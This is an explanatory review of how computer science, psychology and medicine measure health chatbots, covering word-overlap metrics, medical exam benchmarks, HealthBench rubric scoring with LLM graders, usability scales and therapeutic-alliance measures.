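# How computer science, psychology and medicine evaluate health chatbots, and why their results are hard to compare

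## What is a health chatbot, and what can be measured about it?

A health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people about their health, mostly in text and sometimes aloud. Researchers often call it a "conversational agent." One of the earliest chatbots, ELIZA, was a mock psychotherapist. *The Development and Use of Chatbots in Public Health* (Wilson and Marasoiu, 2022) dates it to 1966. Joseph Weizenbaum built it to find key words in what a person typed and turn them into open-ended questions. He argued against using chatbots to treat mental disorders, as the 2026 review *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* recounts, but developers still built them for that purpose.

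### Four common uses

Some chatbots deliver therapy exercises. The best known was Woebot, which used cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested it on people with symptoms of depression and anxiety. In brief daily conversations, Woebot asked about the user's situation and mood, then taught an idea from the therapy through a short video or a word game. On the first day, users received a warning that the program was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

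Other chatbots give advice about symptoms. The user describes a complaint, and the program suggests a cause or indicates how urgently the user should seek care. Many health services turned to these programs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they needed to sort people by urgency without meeting them.

A third use is managing chronic illness. The chatbot sends reminders, records symptoms and coaches the patient over weeks or months. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* (ElshikhIdris, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of such chatbots. The studies include one of a WhatsApp chatbot for type 2 diabetes that more than 8,000 South Africans used, and one of a program for children with asthma and their families in which human staff stayed involved.

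The most common use today is probably getting health information. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a separate health service within the chatbot. OpenAI began opening that service to US adults in July 2026. The company says the service is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. In practice, people do not separate information from diagnosis. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34% use AI chatbots for at least one health purpose and 25% use them to figure out what is causing symptoms.

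### Scripts, stored replies and generated text

The main designs differ in where a reply comes from. A rule-based chatbot follows a prewritten script or decision tree. For example, if the user picks "I slept badly" from a menu, the program moves to the branch on sleep. A retrieval-based chatbot estimates what the user means and picks the best match from a store of existing replies. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, generates a new reply each time. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes two ways developers can adapt a general LLM, by steering it with written instructions or by training it further on medical data. Many products mix designs, so a 2026 meta-analysis, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*,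 has a separate hybrid category for programs that combine scripted therapy modules with generated language.

Researchers classify the same chatbots differently. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes Woebot, Tess and Wysa as retrieval-based. It counts all three as "AI-based", in contrast to rule-based chatbots. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) gives the same three products as examples of rule-based chatbots. Descriptions of how Woebot was built give some support to both classifications. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe a decision tree with suggested responses, while a 2025 review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, describes pattern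 matching that selected the most relevant therapist-approved reply.

The label affects how meta-analyses group studies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines rule-based chatbots broadly enough to include keyword matching and preset recognition of what the user wants. A trial of Woebot could therefore count as evidence for AI chatbots in one meta-analysis and for rule-based chatbots in another.

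The most important difference for measurement is whether anyone has read the replies before a user does. A team can check every line of a script, but evaluators can only sample the replies that an LLM might generate, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. Much of the older trial evidence comes from chatbots whose replies could be checked in advance. Of the 35 experimental studies of mental health chatbots that Li and colleagues gathered up to May 2023, 30 tested retrieval-based programs and only five tested generative ones. Woebot went out of service in 2025.

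### From the program's output to the user's health

*Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures in 132 studies into attributes of the chatbot, the user's experience, and changes in the user. The last group covers both what people learn or do and how their health changes, and it helps to separate the two. Harm also needs its own category, which makes five in total.

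The first thing evaluators can measure is the system's output, which they can judge without involving patients. They can compare replies with reference answers, compute an automatic metric (a score that needs no human judge), or grade replies against criteria that physicians wrote, as OpenAI does for its health service. A program can fail at this stage. Wilson and Marasoiu cite a comparison of ten online symptom checkers for COVID-19, of which only two had a good balance between recognising people who had the disease and clearing people who did not.

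User experience covers satisfaction, ease of use, time spent with the chatbot and any bond that people feel with it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% consider it somewhat helpful. These ratings are good evidence of what people thought of the information but weak evidence that it was right, since someone who asks about an unfamiliar symptom usually can't check the reply.

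Researchers can also measure what the user learns or does, such as understanding an illness, taking medicine on time or going to a doctor. A chatbot can improve one without improving the other. TensioBot, a Telegram chatbot, helped people in Spain measure their own blood pressure. Its developers ran a trial with 112 adults in which the comparison group had paper instructions and the usual care from nurses. Wilson and Marasoiu list this trial among those with moderate gains in knowledge or skills, but also report that the chatbot had no effect on whether people kept to the measuring schedule.

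The fourth thing that can be measured is the user's health, including symptoms, blood pressure, the ability to work and quality of life. Here too, a chatbot that does well on an earlier measure may not improve the next one. In a trial of a chatbot for problem gamblers, also in Wilson and Marasoiu's review, a high proportion of participants completed the programme, but the researchers found no significant effect on their gambling.

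Harm needs to be measured separately from average health outcomes, because an average can improve while a few people get much worse. Small studies can also miss harm because it is rare. Golden and Aboujaoude cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, but only one user in 670, so a study of 200 ordinary users could easily include none. A study of people with depression should expect more, and needs a plan for them. Many early studies had no such plan. Li and colleagues found some form of safety assessment or protection in 15 of their 35 studies, and an assessment of adverse events in just four. Gong and colleagues classify safety as an attribute of the chatbot, which evaluators can assess by rating replies as safe or unsafe, but the number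 of unsafe replies doesn't show how many people came to harm.

Enrico Coiera, a researcher in health informatics, described a similar sequence for information technology in medicine. Abimbola, Keelan and colleagues (2019), in *The medium, the message and the measure*, apply it to telehealth, meaning care at a distance. Coiera's "information value chain" runs from a clinical interaction through information received, a changed decision and altered care to a clinical outcome. Value can drop out at every link. Some new information changes no decision, some changed decisions do not alter care, and some changes in care do nothing for health. Coiera's measure of value is a difference between two expected utilities (EU):

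*Value of information = EU(acting on the new information) − EU(carrying on as before)*

Expected utility here is the probability of improvement multiplied by a value that reflects the cost, pain and suffering involved. If a user does exactly what they would have done without the information, their expected utility doesn't change and the information has no value for their health, however good the text was.

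Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 users get correct advice, half of those 80 change a decision because of it, half of those 40 carry out the decision, and it helps half of those 20. Ten people benefit. If the developers raise the share of correct advice from 80% to 90% and the other proportions stay the same, about 11 people benefit. Most tests of output would easily detect the change and show it as a large improvement, but a trial that measured health would need a very large number of patients to detect the added benefit.

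The chain suits symptom advice, where the point of the conversation is a decision, better than it suits support for depression. A person with depression might feel better from putting worries into words, without making a decision, and might benefit from exercises they found tedious. The chain is best read as a guide to where an effect can be lost, not as a list of steps that every effect on health must pass through.

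### Three teams and one chatbot

In a hypothetical example, three teams test the same version of a chatbot that supports adults with depression, and each concludes that it works. A computer science team runs it on 500 written test messages and reports that its replies are nearly as good as those of trained counsellors. A psychology team gives it to 80 adults for two weeks and reports an average satisfaction of 4.2 out of 5. A medical team runs a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to an intervention or a comparison condition. It measures depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, scores have fallen three points further in the chatbot group than in the comparison group.

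All three teams may have done careful work, but they studied different constructs. A construct is what a researcher wants a measure to capture. The computer scientists wanted to capture the quality of text, the psychologists satisfaction, and the medical team the severity of depression. A reader who saw only the word "works" in the three abstracts would think that they all confirmed the same finding.

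Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. Evidence that a questionnaire is valid for one use does not establish that it is valid for another. Psychologists tested the PHQ-9 with fixed wording, question order and answer options. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that an LLM may paraphrase the questions, reorder them or work them into a longer conversation, so the scores may not be equivalent to standard ones. If the medical team had let the chatbot ask its users the nine questions, the team would have needed separate evidence that people answer them as they do on the standard questionnaire.

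A clinical outcome is a change in a person's health, functioning or quality of life. Only the medical team measured one. For depression, the other two results are only surrogate measures, which stand in for the outcome that matters on the assumption that they predict it. Satisfaction ratings measure satisfaction directly, but they become a surrogate when someone infers from them that the chatbot helped users' depression. That inference may be correct, but the psychology team cannot establish this from its data. The PHQ-9 symptom score can also be a surrogate, for example when a health service uses it to estimate whether patients return to work. A few users could also have become worse despite an average advantage of three points, and none of the three headline results would reveal this.

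Gong and colleagues trace such mismatches to the disciplines, and Wilson and Marasoiu likewise see the standards of public health sometimes conflicting with those used to study how people use computers. Applied to health chatbots in general, the claim is that the priorities of computer science, psychology and medicine lead studies to favour model performance or user satisfaction over clinical outcomes, which makes their results hard to compare and generalise.

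Results from health chatbot studies could be hard to compare even if differences between disciplines aren't the reason. A team with money for only two weeks of testing will probably measure satisfaction, whatever its discipline. Two medical trials that both use the PHQ-9 may still be hard to compare if one tests the chatbot against a waiting list and the other against a self-help book.

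## What do computer scientists measure, and why?

The computer science team in the hypothetical example needed 500 messages, the chatbot's replies and a way to score those replies, but no patients. Computer scientists usually evaluate health chatbots this way, and since the early 2000s they have mainly changed the scoring method. They first counted the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Later they used exam questions, and now they increasingly have one language model grade another against a checklist that physicians wrote.

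### Counting shared words

Researchers at IBM published BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 as a cheap way to score machine translation. It compares a system's text with a reference text that a person wrote. The precision pₙ is the share of the system's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts no more often than it occurs there, so a program gains nothing by repeating one correct word. The formula is:

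*BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)*

The weights w are usually equal and add up to one, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the system's text is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths in words of the reference and the system's text. Without the penalty, a very short reply could get a perfect score.

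Suppose the reference is "you should not stop taking your medication" and an evaluator counts only single words and word pairs. The formula is then BP × √(p₁ × p₂).

| Reply | Single words shared | Word pairs shared | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you should stop taking your medication" | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| "please keep taking it until you see your doctor" | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

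The first reply could put someone in danger, and the second is safe. Even when researchers count sequences of up to four words, as they normally do, the dangerous reply still scores 0.51 and the safe one 0. The dangerous reply scores well because "not" is only one word of seven, even though it reverses the advice.

ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and was designed for summaries, reverses the comparison by measuring how much of the reference appears in the system's text. For single words, the dangerous reply scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the safe one 3/7, or 0.43. Both metrics suit their original tasks better. Good translations of the same sentence tend to share many words, and averaging over hundreds of sentences evens out some of the odd cases, but two good replies to a worried patient may have almost no words in common.

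Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, usually one that it did not see in training. The model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it, and for a text of N words:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | all earlier words))*

If a model gives the four words of a reply the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can compute it throughout training with little extra computation, but it measures how predictable the words are rather than whether they are accurate. A common myth about vaccines may be easier to predict than a correct sentence about a rare drug interaction.

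### Exam questions

Multiple-choice exams avoid the problem of wording because each question has one right answer. The best-known set, MedQA, has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also describes MedMCQA, which has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe.

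Scores on these sets rose quickly. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, reached 86.5% on MedQA (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). In September 2026, the company OpenEvidence announced that its model Darwin had scored 100%, the first perfect result (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026). MedQA can still identify weak models but can no longer distinguish between the best ones.

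An exam question also contains all the information needed to answer it. Oh, Park and Kim (2025) point out in *AutoMedic* that in a clinic, someone has to gather this information by talking to the patient and ordering tests. A model could diagnose every exam case correctly and still fail to ask a real person about a crucial symptom.

### Simulated patients

AutoMedic converts exam questions into conversations between LLMs. An LLM first removes questions that do not concern a specific patient, such as those on molecular mechanisms, and then divides each remaining case among three roles. The model under test plays the doctor and receives only basic data such as age and sex. Another LLM plays the patient and receives the complaint, medical history and habits. A third plays the clinic's staff and gives out test results only when the doctor requests them. After at most 20 turns, the doctor answers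 the original exam question.

Oh and colleagues compare this answer with the one that the same model gives when it sees the full question at once:

*accuracy score = accuracy after conversation × (accuracy after conversation ÷ accuracy on the full question)*

In an invented example, a model that gets 90% of cases right when given the full question but only 60% after a conversation with the patient scores 0.60 × 0.67, or 0.40. A model that gets 50% right both times scores 0.50, even though it gets fewer cases right after a conversation. The formula is useful for studying how much accuracy a model loses in conversation, but a clinic choosing between these two models should prefer the first, despite its lower score.

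AutoMedic also scores empathy. When the conversation ends, the LLM that played the patient rates the doctor from 1 to 5. This is quick and needs no volunteers, but a language model's rating of empathy is a different construct from whether an ill person would feel understood.

Developers also use simulated users to look for unsafe replies about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes long simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each new message from the simulated user depends on the model's last reply, so the test can uncover problems that emerge only after many turns. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI deliberately made these conversations difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.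 Researchers can use the rates to compare models in difficult conversations, but not to estimate how many users receive an unsafe reply.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers health in general and has inspired several similar benchmarks. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and either a layperson or a health professional. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, and each conversation has its own rubric, a checklist of what a good reply should or should not contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study that applied these rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results, counted between 2 and 48 criteria per conversation, with a median of 12.

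Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply earns the positive points by including something desirable, and it loses points when it contains an error or omission that a negative criterion describes. The score for one conversation is:

*score = points received ÷ sum of all positive points available*

Ravichandran and colleagues work through an example with DR. INFO, a medical assistant from their company, Synduct. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment with clotting factor.

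| Criterion | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The reply received −3 out of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call the emergency team, it would have received 17 points, a score of 0.68. That one sentence would have raised the score by 0.8, which seems right for a patient who may be bleeding to death, but it would hardly have changed the score on a word-overlap metric.

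The overall score is the average over all conversations. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) report in *JHealthBench-L* that only this average is cut off at 0 and 1, so a conversation with a negative score lowers it. The procedure in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. This difference could matter on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations on which leading models did badly. The paper reports scores of 0.68 for DR. INFO and 0.46 for GPT-5 on this subset. If Synduct scored DR. INFO, its own product, with this procedure and took GPT-5's score from OpenAI, part of the gap could come from the different treatment of negative scores.

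### Checking the automatic grader

Scoring one model on the whole benchmark takes tens of thousands of yes-or-no judgments. OpenAI uses an LLM, GPT-4.1, to make them. For each one, GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, then decides whether the reply meets that criterion.

To find out whether GPT-4.1 could do this, OpenAI compared it with physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data: 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply together with one criterion. The measure of agreement was macro F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses the same measure, defines F1 for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", as:

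*F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)*

TP is the number of times the grader gives that verdict correctly, FP the number of times it gives it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that always gives the more common verdict scores poorly. Physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgments, so a program that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", and its macro F1 only about 0.44.

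GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, so the result is reproducible. The score is also about as good as could be expected, because the physicians often disagreed among themselves. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. The physicians were not unanimous in 22.5% of cases.

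Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians disagreed. Most of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad replies and to split on borderline ones. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of it.

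These results support using GPT-4.1 in place of one more physician when averaging thousands of judgments, but they give much less support for trusting its judgment of a single reply. The published comparison with physicians also covered only 34 "consensus criteria", which many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded a sample in which 85% of the criteria were each written for one specific conversation. GPT-4.1 may judge those equally well, but the comparison does not show this.

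*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a stricter test of whether an automatic grader is good enough. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged replies to 159 items, and their majority vote became the reference. The grader passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its confidence interval included their average.

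When LLM judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, another weakness is that the ratings can be too similar. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had both people and LLMs rate chatbot replies to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The people were 15 native speakers who use chatbots regularly. The LLMs' ratings were very stable but fell within a narrow range. Human ratings varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and small factual differences. Stable ratings are convenient for comparing systems, but if nearly all of them are similar, a real difference between two chatbots may look trivial.

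### What current models score

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on HealthBench and three related tests. HealthBench Consensus includes only conversations with criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The maximum score on each test is 100.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
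| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria even if readers find it tiresome. On HealthBench, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters its replies average above 2,000, and gains points at the same rate below that length. GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 58.4 to 56.5. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1,760, and its score rose from 56.9 to 58.3. Without the adjustment, the older model would have scored higher.

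This makes older results hard to interpret. In an earlier OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on HealthBench, o3 scored 59.8 and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2, all without the adjustment. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score of 56.9 is lower than GPT-5's. This could mean that the newer model performs worse, but it could also reflect shorter replies or changes in how OpenAI ran the test.

OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, a level above which differences in score mostly reflect noise. This is plausible, given how often physicians disagree about the criteria. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead, partly because gains on that test better predicted gains on its other internal evaluations. Those evaluations also test models, so this is evidence that the benchmarks are consistent with each other, but it is little evidence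 about patients.

Independent rankings measure other things. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* is a weighted average of six tests, none of which involves a patient. The tests cover skills including medical knowledge, reasoning over long patient records and the use of software tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with a score of 58. GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench is almost the same, but the two scores can't be compared because they come from different tests.

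### Why the discipline works this way

There are strong practical reasons to use these tests. A developer can change a model, run it on the same conversations, scored by the same criteria, and soon see whether the score went up. The developer doesn't have to recruit patients, obtain their consent or follow them for months, and no one is harmed if the model gives terrible advice.

A shared benchmark also makes it easy to compare a new system with earlier ones. Ravichandran and colleagues could take scores for competing models from published HealthBench results instead of testing every model themselves. They could also update their August 2025 paper with scores from February 2026 and a comparison with the GPT-5 family, whereas a medical team cannot add new treatments to a finished trial.

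Publishing habits reinforce this. Computer scientists publish much of their work at annual conferences with fixed deadlines, and reviewers usually expect a new system to beat older ones on a test they recognise. Hamna and colleagues carried out their project between June and August 2025 and published it at a conference the following April. A trial that began in June might still have been recruiting participants in August, and the developer could have replaced the chatbot before the results came out.

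The best defence of benchmarks is that no one can run a trial of every model version. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes five models. Testing each on 200 people, a modest number, would take 1,000 people before adding a comparison group. It would also be hard to justify giving patients a chatbot that had already failed to recognise emergencies in a written test. Researchers can use benchmarks to rule out weak systems with little effort, and keep their own and patients' time for the few that might work.

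This is a good argument for screening, but screening only helps if the test rejects the right systems. Screening with BLEU would have kept the dangerous reply about medication and rejected the safe one. MedQA and HealthBench Consensus can still identify a model that is far behind, but they barely separate the leading ones. HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional leave more room for improvement, but only studies with users can show whether models that score higher on them also give users better results. And because screening is a first step, the argument doesn't support a developer who tells the public that a chatbot works on the basis of screening alone.

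### What the scores leave unmeasured

The largest omission is the user. HealthBench fixes the user's messages in advance and ends with the model's reply, so it cannot capture a user misreading the reply, forgetting to mention a medicine or delaying care. It can establish that a model told someone to go to hospital, but it does not test any of the later links in Coiera's information value chain. Simulated patients restore some of the conversation, but they have no health outcomes to measure.

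In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI systems take on whole clinical workflows, benchmarks should assess their reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. A system that reached the right diagnosis after ordering ten unnecessary scans would then score worse than one that reached it with a single blood test. This would be a better test of the system, but it would still not measure a patient's health.

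Averages can hide rare harm here too. If a new version of a model gave very bad advice in 50 of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations, and its score in each of those fell from 0.6 to −0.4, its overall score would drop by one point out of 100. That is less than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and small improvements elsewhere could cancel it out.

Rubrics also have gaps, because physicians can only write criteria for errors they anticipate. Hisada and colleagues note earlier findings that rubric grading can miss unexpected mistakes. This is a particular concern with LLMs, which may invent a drug interaction that no physician would have thought to include.

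What counts as a good answer also depends on where the user lives. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japan, then compared the result with a plain machine translation. In one case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have caused a correct statement to be penalised, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The two versions ranked 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. But similar rankings can hide many individual judgments that are wrong for the country. Among the criteria whose wording had changed, the verdict changed in 17.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work.

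Finally, the tested model may differ from the chatbot that people use. Hisada and colleagues followed HealthBench in testing models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to its product. OpenAI likewise runs many of its safety tests without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a health service that adds its own instructions, documents and filters has built a different system, which may be safer or less safe than the model tested.

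## What do psychologists and researchers of human-computer interaction measure, and why?

The psychology team in the hypothetical example reported an average satisfaction of 4.2 out of 5. Researchers of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology, might have used the same questionnaire. Reviews often merge the two fields. Gong and colleagues, for example, group measures from both under user experience.

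Researchers of human-computer interaction (HCI) want to know whether people can use a chatbot and will keep using it, so that designers can fix whatever gets in the way. Psychologists study states that nobody can observe directly, such as trust or low mood, so they need evidence that a questionnaire captures the intended state. They also want to know the process by which a person changes. If a user finds a chatbot's menus easy to use but its exercises irrelevant to their problem, an HCI researcher could record a good usability score, while a psychologist would suspect that the therapy had gone wrong. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a person's working relationship with an app from their satisfaction with the product.

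HCI researchers often begin their work before there is a chatbot to test. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, gathered 1,370 health questions from sources such as Google Search and a Fitbit forum, and surveyed 555 users of a prototype. They identified four kinds of need: general knowledge, insight into one's own data, wellness advice and help with symptoms. A medical exam tests a chatbot's general knowledge much better than its ability to interpret a user's own data, for example to explain how last month's step counts affected their resting heart rate.

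### Ten statements about ease of use

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 as a "quick and dirty" measure for any kind of system. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and are scored as the user's answer minus 1, while the even-numbered ones are negative and are scored as 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

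The table shows the scoring for one invented set of answers. Its statements are shortened from the version in *AI-Based Rehabilitation System for Congenital Muscular Torticollis*, a usability study of a physical rehabilitation system.

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use this often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
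| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 32, so the score is 80. Researchers interpret this score by comparing it with the average scores of other systems, not as a percentage. Those averages have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 12.5. If they follow a normal distribution, a chatbot with an average of 80 would score higher than about 83% of the systems.

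In *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (2022), Hyzy, Bond and colleagues tested whether this benchmark suits health apps. They collected 117 scores for 114 apps, most of them for physical health. Physical activity apps averaged 83.3 and all the others 68.05, almost exactly the benchmark. An asthma chatbot that scored 76 would therefore be above the average for the other health apps but below the average for physical activity apps. Many of the scores were also very imprecise because they came from six people on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, which is typical, an average of 68 from six people is compatible with a true average from about 47 to 89.

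Some of the statements are poorly suited to health chatbots. A person with a rash may need a symptom checker only once, and strongly disagreeing with the first statement takes 10 points off an otherwise perfect score. None of the ten statements concerns the accuracy of the advice, so an easy-to-use chatbot that gave dangerously wrong advice could score 100.

Researchers have responded by replacing general usability questionnaires or adding others. *A nurse versus a chatbot*, a trial with women receiving chemotherapy for breast cancer, used the 16-item Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, which also covers the chatbot's personality, understanding and handling of errors. *Toward a Conversational Agent to Support the Self-Management of Adults*, a study of a chatbot for sickle cell disease, kept the System Usability Scale but added a scale measuring whether patients found the information useful.

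### Satisfaction, logs and interviews

Researchers may also simply ask users how satisfied they were or whether they would recommend the chatbot. The answers help a designer choose between two versions, but they do not show whether users understood the advice or followed it.

Engagement logs record what people did, such as how many messages they sent, how long they stayed and whether they came back. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed users of Clare, an LLM chatbot for mental health that people can text or phone. Even among the 53 users who stayed for at least four weeks and completed the assessment, the average number of messages fell from 10 in the first week to fewer than three in the fourth, and calls fell from 1.8 to 0.4 a week.

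Usage logs do not depend on users' memory or goodwill, but they need interpretation. A user who leaves after a week may have found the chatbot useless or solved their problem. Heavy use can be a bad sign. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about AI for mental health, found that people who described a strong bond but negative feelings about their use often reported addiction or emotional dependence.

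Interviews can help explain such patterns. Researchers may also ask people to keep a diary, or to think aloud while using a chatbot, which shows where they get stuck. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary and interview study of people who used Wysa and Woebot, found that 18 of 26 participants described a strong or light emotional bond with at least one chatbot. The study shows that some users feel such bonds and records how they describe them, but 26 participants are too few to establish how common the bonds are among all users.

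### From therapists to chatbots

In 1979, long before therapy apps, the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed that a good working alliance between client and therapist has three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks that should achieve them, and an emotional bond. In therapy with human therapists, a better alliance is consistently associated with better results.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the short revised Working Alliance Inventory. The inventory has four items for each part of the alliance, and clients rate each item from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), according to *CARE* (2026), a study of automated alliance ratings. To use it for a chatbot, researchers usually replace the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name.

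The largest study of this kind came from Woebot's developer. In the first Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues noticed that users called the program "a friend" and a "fun little dude," but they did not measure alliance. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues measured it in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), among adults who signed up for the app in 2019 and 2020. Three to five days after registration, Woebot asked them the 12 questions, along with two about depression. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 (about 20%) answered all the questions within five days of first use.

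| Part of the alliance | Average (1–5) | Highest-scoring item | Lowest-scoring item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 3.84 | Woebot and I respect each other (4.20) | Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do (3.54) |
| Goals | 3.25 | We are working towards goals we agreed on (3.54) | We collaborate on setting goals (2.88) |
| Tasks | 2.99 | What we do will help me make the changes I want (3.28) | I am clearer about how I might change (2.53) |

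The bond score was close to earlier results for cognitive behavioural therapy with human therapists, which were 4.0 for individual therapy and 3.8 for group therapy. It hardly varied with the severity of users' depression (the correlation was −0.04), and users with the most severe symptoms averaged 3.78.

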